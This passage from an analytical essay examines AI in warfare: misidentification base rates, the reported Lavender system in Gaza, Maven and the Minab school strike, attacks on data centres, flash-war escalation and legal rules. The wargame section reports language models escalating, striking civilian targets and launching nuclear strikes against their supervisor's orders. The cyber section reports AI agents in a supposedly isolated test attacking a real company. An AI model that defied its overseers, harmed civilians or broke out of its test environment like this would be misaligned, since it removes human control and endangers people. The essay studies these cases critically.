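| Military vehicles | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 980 | 20 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 49% | 98% |
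| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98% | 97% |

This is the Patriot calculation again, for a classifier that also misses some real targets. If it finds a share s of the M military vehicles and wrongly flags a share f of the C civilian ones, the share of its targets that are really military is

P = sM / (sM + fC)

The software is the same in both columns, so the improvement from 49 to 98 per cent came entirely from the departure of 960 civilian vehicles. To do as well on an ordinary day, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, or from one civilian vehicle in 50 to one in about 2,450. A manufacturer that tests its drone on an evacuated range, or an army that uses it where few civilians remain, may therefore credit the AI with an improvement that came from civilians leaving.

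The last row of the table shows that the classifier gives the right answer for 98 per cent of vehicles on the ordinary day. It scores this well because it correctly ignores nearly all the civilian vehicles, but half of the targets it identifies are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would also score 98 per cent. An advertised accuracy figure therefore means little unless the seller also states how many civilian objects were in the test.

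Raising the threshold reduces the share of targets that are civilian. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 60 per cent of military vehicles but wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of civilian ones. On the ordinary day it flags 12 military vehicles and about two civilian ones, so 86 per cent of its targets are military. But it also misses eight of the 20 military vehicles instead of one, and a commander who is losing may not accept that.

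The share of targets that are civilian also rises as the drones destroy military vehicles. If they destroy 15 of the 20 military vehicles and the townspeople keep driving, the classifier at its original setting flags about five military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so four in five targets are civilian. If an army keeps its drones flying until they stop finding targets, much of the harm to civilians will come near the end.

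Repeated passes also add to the errors. If every civilian vehicle has an independent 2 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm each day, about half will have done so at least once after 35 days. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that confuses one type of tractor with a gun carrier will tend to do so every time. The false alarms are therefore concentrated on the owners of those tractors, and other people face fewer of them.

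A person who checks each target can remove many of the false alarms. If she catches nine in ten of them on the ordinary day, only two of the 21 remaining targets are false alarms. But she may catch fewer because of automation bias, and no one can check the targets of a drone that has lost its communications link.

### Suchman's objection to machine recognition

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but Suchman argues that they cannot do what the law requires. She spent 20 years studying how people and machines work together at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She first made the argument to the United Nations experts in 2016 and restates it in a chapter of the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis, where she explains why no definition of a civilian can be turned into a recognition algorithm. The main treaty defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the law relies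 on people to apply that definition with common sense. Infrared sensors can detect a human body, but they cannot determine whether the person is a civilian.

She also argues that anyone following a rule such as "do not attack the wounded" has to recognise when it applies, and that no list of conditions written beforehand will cover every case. People can still use such rules because they understand the situation they are in. A machine, in her view, needs its designers to specify the conditions unambiguously, and in war opponents work hard to undermine the designers' assumptions. She concludes that autonomous systems can be reliable only where engineers can specify and stabilise the surroundings, as they can around a robot on an assembly line.

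Suchman borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised American plans for missile defence in the 1980s. Software can follow its specification correctly and still be unreliable, because the specification may not fit the conditions in which people use the software. Laboratory tests can show that a classifier finds 95 per cent of the tanks in its test pictures, but not that the next town will resemble those pictures. Suchman thinks the trial and error that would normally settle this is impossible with weapons that kill.

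Software recognises cats very well after seeing enough examples, although nobody has a definition of a cat that can become an algorithm either. Suchman responds to this objection in a footnote, saying that machine learning still depends on the data somebody has collected. That is true, but training data can be very broad, so it doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that people who label pictures of cats can see whether they are right, whereas a photograph of a man on a motorcycle does not show whether he is a courier for an armed group or is delivering food. Labels of "fighter" or "civilian" in the training data would often be guesses, and the software would learn to reproduce them.

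Some of her argument is also dated. She wrote in 2016 that AI had made no progress on situational awareness in unpredictable surroundings. Current software can describe a street scene in some detail, and could probably tell a funeral from a military column much of the time. This progress makes her claim of impossibility harder to defend for visible facts, such as a white flag or a stretcher. It makes little difference for facts that a camera can't show, such as that a man who works at a barracks is a cook.

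### People misidentify too

Soldiers do not always understand the situation either. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots attacked British armoured vehicles near Basra and killed a soldier, Matty Hull. The vehicles carried orange panels to show that they were friendly, but the pilots mistook the panels for rockets. A classifier trained to recognise British armoured vehicles might have prevented the attack.

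On 29 August 2021, American drone crews in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation and was carrying water containers. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. More accurate object recognition would not have helped, because the crews identified the car correctly but misunderstood what the driver was doing. Hours of video only gave them more movements to misinterpret.

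Suchman accepts that it is becoming harder for soldiers to tell military targets from civilians, because fighters no longer stay in recognisable battle zones, the flood of data contains more noise, and automation leaves less time. Some human errors therefore result from the machines' pace, and these are weak evidence for giving the machines more of the work.

Examples cannot settle whether soldiers or software misidentify more people. A fair test would present both with the same mix of civilians and fighters, and let the soldier do things a small drone usually cannot, such as shout at a man to stop or wait to see whether he puts down what he is carrying. Suchman puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons, which seems fair, if only because they own the test results.

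### Lavender and the home alerts in Gaza

The best-known attempt to find human targets with software is the Israeli army's reported use of a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army also had a system called the Gospel, which proposed buildings as targets.

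In this account, Lavender's target profile described a person's habits. It learned from data about known militants and looked for similar features in other residents, such as changing phones often or sharing a messaging group with a militant. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and at its peak it marked some 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said that police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants could score highly because they communicated in similar ways, and that someone who had acquired a militant's old phone could too.

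Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to the armed groups. The sources said the army then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying data. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women.

An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would be 3,700 people. This rate is a share of those marked, so it already reflects the number of civilians, unlike the 2 per cent in the vehicle example. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrongly marked people would be about one civilian in 600. That is far better than the imaginary vehicle classifier, but it would still have put thousands of innocent people on the list. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a sample from the first weeks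 is weak evidence about later versions of the list, and its result depends on whom the checkers counted as a member.

Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 300 people one week. That is a lot of intelligence officers, but a large army could supply them, and Israel could have attacked many of the suspects later or not at all.

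A second system, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and sent an alert when one of them entered his family's home. According to the officers, the army found it easier to locate and bomb suspects there than during fighting. The alerts directed attacks to the moment when a suspect was most likely to be with his wife and children, which is the opposite of keeping attacks away from civilians, as the separation claim says AI can do. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and officers said that the army sometimes destroyed a house with the family inside after the suspect had left.

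Two of the sources said that the army allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. At the lower limit of 15, a hundred attacks could kill up to 1,500 civilians besides the suspects. Correcting all of Lavender's errors would cancel ten of those attacks, but the other 90, all on real militants, could still kill up to 1,350. So if the officers' account is right, a perfect classifier would have prevented only a small part of the harm. Most of it would have come from the army's decision about how many relatives and neighbours it would accept killing in an attack on one junior militant.

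The Israeli military rejects this account. It told reporters that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal requirements. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

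The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that officers consulted a computer system that held information on suspected militants. The army's denial of any predictive system is harder to accept. The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which a data-science chief from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that had helped to find Hamas operatives in 2021. He added that people made the decisions. Six anonymous officers contradict the army about the quality of the checks, and the army has a strong interest in its reputation. Approval logs showing how long officers spent on each name would settle this dispute, but the army has not published any.

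Suchman calls the Israeli use of algorithmic targeting criminal. In Bächle and Bareis, she connects it with American "signature strikes", in which analysts matched people's behaviour to a pattern they thought typical of terrorists. She thinks the unreliability of such stereotypes discredited that practice. She also adopts the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control, which separates software that offers a person several targets to choose from and software that picks one for a person to approve. According to Sharkey, only the first might leave enough control. Lavender produced a long list, but an officer who had 20 seconds to consider a single name was approving a target the software had picked.

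### AI decision support in the Iran war

American forces also used AI to prepare attacks in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven is software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. It is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options for people to decide on, and nobody has shown that it launched a weapon.

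*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of how staff used Maven. They used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking them against the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in minutes with Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays a report by The Atlantic, puts the number of targets hit in the first weeks at 13,000.

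Anthropic also provided its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to the Bloomberg article that NDTV carried. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amnesty International USA reports that he also told Bloomberg he did not know whether, or how, the military had used it to select targets in Iran. Without that knowledge, a supplier can't vouch for the results, whatever its terms of service require.

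### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. Bloomberg reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175.

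The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and Just Security notes that the same block still contained buildings of the Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 the school and the base had separate entrances and walls between them. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

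The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, citing The New York Times, that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture. Either the imagery was taken before that picture, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

The site went into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven's AI. The staff had expected it to flag out-of-date information. The officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

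None of this shows that AI mistook a school for a military base. People had classified the site as military years earlier and later failed to correct the record. Former officials blamed humans and out-of-date data rather than AI, according to Air Force Times. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds partly autonomous drones in Ukraine, says the strike was almost certainly aimed at given coordinates. He had no inside knowledge, but Tomahawks normally do attack coordinates, so software probably never classified the building as military from images of it.

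The same kind of mistake is possible without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong address for the arms agency they meant to hit and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead. In both cases somebody had noticed a problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the attack.

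AI may still have contributed in Minab. Staff who believe that software will catch old data have less reason to look for it themselves, and fewer people check a target list prepared in minutes than one prepared in hours. This is what the officials meant by over-reliance, which they named as a cause alongside the rush to finalise targets and cuts in staff. Their account is anonymous, and officials from a military under investigation might prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir, the contractor, has an interest in avoiding that blame. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already caught some anomalies. If so, a useful check was technically possible, but nobody had built it before the war.

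Even if 99.9 per cent of the classifications behind 13,000 targets had been correct, 13 would have been wrong. Planners can find such errors only by checking again, but officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several civilian-protection teams that did this by about 90 per cent in total, and that Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take ten people just over one working week, and one person more than 12 weeks. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A review was not compulsory and might not have found the school, but a football pitch is the sort of thing that a person checking for civilians would look for.

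Matviyuk instead sees the main problem as the school's closeness to the military object. That closeness explains how the old label arose, but not why the missile hit the school. Investigators appointed by the United Nations concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so a more accurate missile would have hit the same classrooms.

Those investigators reported on 17 September 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that American forces knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. They also wrote that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Bloomberg's sources instead describe an old database entry. Both accounts could be true,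 since planners might have believed a commander was at a site they had already listed as a base, but the difference matters for deciding who should have checked what. The US State Department said it gives the findings no credibility.

The American inquiry could resolve this, but its results are not public. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that by 11 March a preliminary military finding held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same month, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

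In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials involved say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

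## How fighting between machines reaches people

Suppose two armies fight using only uncrewed vehicles, in a desert that has been properly checked for people. The vehicles may still depend on software running in a city building, which the enemy can attack. The clash might also grow into a larger war before either government understands what is happening. Or one side might lose all its vehicles and buy more, leading its enemy to look for a target whose loss would hurt more.

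### The computers behind the weapons

A drone can carry enough computing power to recognise a tank, but combining satellite pictures, radar tracks and intercepted calls for a whole front takes far more. Armies increasingly rent that power from cloud companies, whose data centres (buildings full of networked computers) also serve banks and shops. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Ukraine runs its battle-management system on a public cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts Maven, the software that American staff used to prepare targets in the Iran war.

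On 1 March 2026, the second day of that war, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The best evidence is a statement from AWS, which reports structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). Some reports say Iran struck all three buildings, but AWS says the drone in Bahrain landed nearby. Iran may have missed the data centre or been aiming at something else.

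About 60 AWS services failed or slowed down, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists banking, payments and delivery apps among those affected. The disruption looked limited in the first days because AWS divides each region into availability zones (AZs), separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. But a second zone in Bahrain failed in April. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported in September that AWS could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates. AWS said the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved in time, though most customers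 in Bahrain had moved theirs.

Iranian media said the aim was to find out what role the centres played in supporting the enemy's forces. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that an attacker has to establish this first. It found no public information that any military was using these buildings, and American rules generally require contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on its bases. RUSI's researchers doubt that Iran knew whether one was. They think Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, or to warn companies that work for the US military.

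There could still have been a military reason to use local servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between the Gulf and Virginia, some 11,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 0.11 seconds. That delay makes no difference to a list of targets, but it could matter for software that helps to steer a drone. The strikes are therefore good evidence that data centres have become targets and that civilians lose services as a result, but they provide almost no evidence about whether bombing a data centre slows down an enemy's AI.

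Iran was probably not the only side to strike data centres. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's servers

In September 2026 Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres. CNews, a Russian technology site, lists more than half a dozen data centres and telecoms sites that the Russian military hit that month and in early October. Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed intelligence or carried military internet traffic. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at another data centre, and its owner, Datagroup, said it could not restore operations, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On 2 December Russia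 hit a centre in Dnipro, which the Russian ministry said handled satellite images for the Ukrainian army.

In October, Ukraine retaliated by attacking three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* reports that this disrupted email, payments and navigation. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point said its drones had disabled part of the largest, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga region, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Drones also hit a finance ministry data centre more than 600 miles from the front. The centre reportedly held the national tax database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. A tax database has little to do with steering drones, so the likeliest military argument for attacking one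 is the one Ukraine made about oil tankers, that the money pays for the war.

Backups can protect civilians well. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in Scientific American that MiroHost, a hosting company in Kyiv, lost its data centre on 23 September while its staff were in a shelter. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

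An army can do the same with its targeting software. Suppose it keeps copies in four data centres, each of which also serves a million people. An enemy that destroys one cuts off a million people and leaves the army with three copies. The enemy would have to destroy all four to stop the software. Backups make a single strike less useful, but they also give a determined attacker more buildings to hit, and some may be in countries that are not at war. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on neutral territory could widen a conflict. Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London made a similar point to Kahn about drone wars, in which the command centres and servers may be far from the front.

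### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

A civilian building becomes a military objective if its use, or intended use, contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Just Security explains that the particular building has to serve the armed forces, so Amazon's having a contract with the Pentagon isn't enough. The Intercept's (2026) suggestion that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories is therefore too broad as a general statement. The prevailing view is that buildings, like people, are presumed civilian in case of doubt. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian strikes likely war crimes.

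Lawyers disagree about how the law treats an attack on a data centre that serves both an army and the public. Suppose 5 per cent of its servers run military software and the rest belong to shops and clinics. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is then a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers. The Red Cross holds that losing those servers counts as civilian harm, and that the attacker must look for a way to spare them, such as disabling the military software with a cyber operation.

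Both views require the attacker to consider deaths it can foresee, such as those of patients whose hospital loses a vital system, but not the inconvenience of a failed card payment. But cloud companies don't publish which customers' systems are in which building, and they move work between buildings all the time. An attacker who cannot find out that a hospital depends on a server may not have to consider the hospital.

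An attacker can also stop a data centre without hitting the servers, by destroying its cooling units or its electricity supply. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026) makes the legal case for attacking power stations. Such attacks would hurt civilians far more than the loss of a server hall, because water pumps and hospitals use the same electricity.

### Cyberattacks that spread

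About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers broke into the network that managed a satellite internet service of the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. Ukrainian forces used the service, so it was an obvious military target. But households across Europe used it too, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept turning, and the damage did not spread beyond Viasat's network. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia.

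In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, it stole passwords, used them and a flaw in Windows to enter other computers on the network, and scrambled their contents beyond recovery. Within hours it had spread from Ukraine to other countries through the internal networks of international companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the drug maker Merck had trouble producing a vaccine. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, although the malware also infected Russian companies.

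NotPetya, which contained no AI, is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of a weapon with the human out of the loop. No one approved its individual targets or could call it back. Its target profile was, in effect, any Windows computer it could reach.

A narrower profile can limit the harm even when malware spreads. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers but was built to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. AI could help an attacker write such conditions, or find new ways into networks whose contents nobody has checked. In July 2026, AI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber test attacked a real company. This was not a military operation, but it shows that software boundaries can fail.

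### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Market regulators later traced the fall to a sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An investment fund had left the sale to a program that kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program sold in proportion to volume. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program with that rule raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared. Every program was working as designed. The fall in futures ended after the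 exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds.

Paul Scharre fears a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 flash crash. Two navies might patrol the same waters with armed uncrewed boats, each navy keeping secret the rules its boats follow when they respond to the other side. One boat jams another, the second fires a warning shot, and a third treats the shot as an attack. Engineers on each side can test their own rules but not how the two sets interact. Scharre stresses that no referee can halt a war the way one can halt trading on a stock exchange. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the crash.

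Speed alone does not make such a clash grow. Suppose each response is r times as strong as the one before. After n responses the strength is

L = L₀rⁿ

If r is 1.2 and the boats respond every two seconds, the exchange is about 237 times as violent after a minute. If people take ten minutes to approve each response, reaching that level takes five hours, and someone will probably have telephoned the other side by then. If r is 0.8, the clash dies out within the minute, so machines with restrained rules would calm things down just as quickly. The danger is that r may be above 1 without either navy intending it, because each one's software overestimates what the other has just done.

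Physical weapons are also slower than trades. A drone boat needs minutes to reach its target and can fire only the ammunition it carries, so Scharre's comparison fits jamming, cyberattacks and missile defence better than it fits a fleet of boats. Deception, however, is a bigger problem in war than on the stock market, because fooling the enemy's sensors is an ordinary and mostly lawful tactic, while deceiving other traders with fake orders is a crime. In 2016 a London trader pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he never meant to carry out, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

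No flash war is known to have happened, and one incident suggests that uncrewed machines can also help prevent escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian general said his forces had spared a nearby aircraft with 35 people on board. President Trump approved strikes in return and then called them off, saying killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The lack of a crew apparently made Iran more willing to shoot, but it also made the loss easier for the United States to accept. People made both decisions, and Trump had hours to change his mind.

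Even Schmidt, who expects most weapons to work with less human approval, makes an exception for nuclear weapons. He told Gardels that the case for speed is weakest there, because a machine working as designed could act on bad data before anyone could stop it.

### Wargames and language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the research organisation RAND tested some of these ideas. People played governments in an imaginary East Asian crisis in which armed forces had AI and autonomous systems. Some players switched their systems to autonomous operation to show resolve, and the speed of these systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, and it predates today's language models. But a threat is more believable if the government making it can no longer withdraw it, so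 a government in a crisis might choose to loosen human control even when jamming or short warning times don't require it.

Since then, researchers have put language models in the players' roles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose very violent or nuclear actions. They also report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. In that study's 14,400 simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

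*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the targets that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. Every model chose some civilian targets, with violation rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the simulations went on, with the score for accepted harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Companies have since replaced all three models with better ones.

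In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. The models never chose to give in, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

These results are alarming as descriptions of how the models behave, but they are weak evidence about what states would do. A model playing a president loses nothing if its simulated country is destroyed, and it may have learned from thrillers how such crises unfold. It also chooses from a list of actions written by a researcher, and including a nuclear strike on that list can encourage the model to choose it. A real president has more time to think, and has ministers, allies and generals who may refuse to go along. Drinkall says that his study does not predict how systems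 adapted for military use would behave.

The simulations are better evidence that the choice of model matters. If one model proposes four times as many attacks on civilian objects as another, an army should test planning software for this before buying it. To find out whether such software makes war more likely, researchers would need experienced officers to play the same crisis with and without its advice.

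### Can a war end when the machines are gone?

If no soldiers die in a battle, it may be unclear why the loser should accept defeat. In a simple model, a government keeps fighting as long as

pV > C

where p is its chance of getting what it wants, V is what that is worth to it, and C is the cost of going on. Losing a cheap drone adds very little to C, and if a replacement arrives the next day, p stays the same.

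The enemy then has a reason to attack something else. Ukraine's factories could make about 12,000 drones a day in 2025. Russia would have to destroy more than that every day to shrink the stock, so it is more efficient to bomb the factories, where the workers are civilians. Crews are another useful target, since a skilled pilot takes longer to replace than a drone. If destroying factories and killing crews do not lower p enough, the enemy can try to raise C by attacking cities.

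NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 partly followed this pattern. The alliance lost nobody to enemy fire in 78 days of bombing. When attacks on air defences and troops did not bring a quick settlement, it bombed more bridges, factories and parts of the electricity grid. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing. Yugoslavia gave in, but historians still argue over how much the bombing of infrastructure contributed, since Russia had also withdrawn its support and NATO was discussing an invasion.

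The political scientist Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) gives reason to doubt the last step of the argument. Pape concludes from the history of air campaigns that making civilians suffer rarely forces a government to yield, and that convincing the government its forces cannot win works better. In the model, this means lowering p, which destroying an army's machines does if the army can't replace them. A country that has lost its robots and air defences can foresee what will happen next and may settle before it does.

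Something similar happened in 1898, when the United States destroyed Spain's squadrons in the Philippines and off Cuba. Spain asked for peace within weeks, although it still had more than 100,000 soldiers in Cuba. Without ships, it could not supply them. Hundreds of Spanish sailors had died, but the loss of the ships decided the matter. Japan had also lost most of its navy and merchant fleet by the summer of 1945, but it surrendered only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack.

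The difference in V helps to explain this. Spain could survive the loss of its colonies, whereas Japan's leaders feared for the survival of their state. A war over an uninhabited island might well end when one side runs out of drones, but a government that believes it is fighting for its existence will probably send people once its machines are gone. That would still be consistent with Schmidt's prediction that humans will go in last.

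### Fewer soldiers at risk

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), machine-learning researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that protecting soldiers is itself a danger. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons harm no more civilians than soldiers do. They worry that because voters and families punish governments for dead soldiers, a strong country that fights with robots can attack a weak one with less opposition at home. Rival powers may also start small clashes that grow. The weak country, which can no longer deter an invasion by killing invaders, may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians.

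There is some evidence for the first part. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" within about two months unless Congress approves them. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops, no American casualties and no serious threat of any. But Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses, so losses do not restrain every government. The restraint depends on citizens being able to find out how many soldiers have died and punish the government for it.

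Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that more frequent wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one. How many more depends on who dies. If robots reduce the deaths in an average war by a share s, the total stays the same when the number of wars rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Suppose a typical war kills 10,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians, and robots prevent nine in ten of the soldiers' deaths. Each war then kills 11,000 people, 45 per cent fewer than before, and the benefit disappears if wars become 1.8 times as common. If robots kept civilians equally safe, wars would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether the machines keep the fighting away from everyone or only from a country's own troops. Nobody has a good estimate of how much more often governments would fight if they had robots.

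The survival of 9,000 soldiers in this example is a real benefit, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that reducing casualties is a reasonable aim in isolation. Many soldiers are conscripts who had no say in the war. Some defenders of autonomous weapons add that machines would spare soldiers the burden of killing and the psychological harm that can follow. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz call the broader case for such weapons compelling but speculative, and fear that removing people from the act of killing would weaken their moral restraint.

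Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield so that politicians hesitate to go to war. This would deliberately expose soldiers to danger, and it is hard to see how an officer could explain that to a platoon if a robot was available. A legislature could also make politicians hesitate by requiring a vote before any attack, including one that risks no soldiers. But a vote protects the people under attack much less if the voters expect to lose only machines.

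## What military policy and international law require

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, or confines such weapons to places without civilians. American policy does neither, although officials often talk as if it required human approval for each attack.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the department issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but tanks in general or a particular model of tank are not.

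The jammed drone on the Ukrainian test field would therefore be semi-autonomous, because a person had picked its target and the software only steered. The directive lists terminal guidance as an example. A drone permitted under Carey's map to attack any armoured vehicle in a cell would be autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons need no special approval, even if they cross a village for half a minute with nobody watching.

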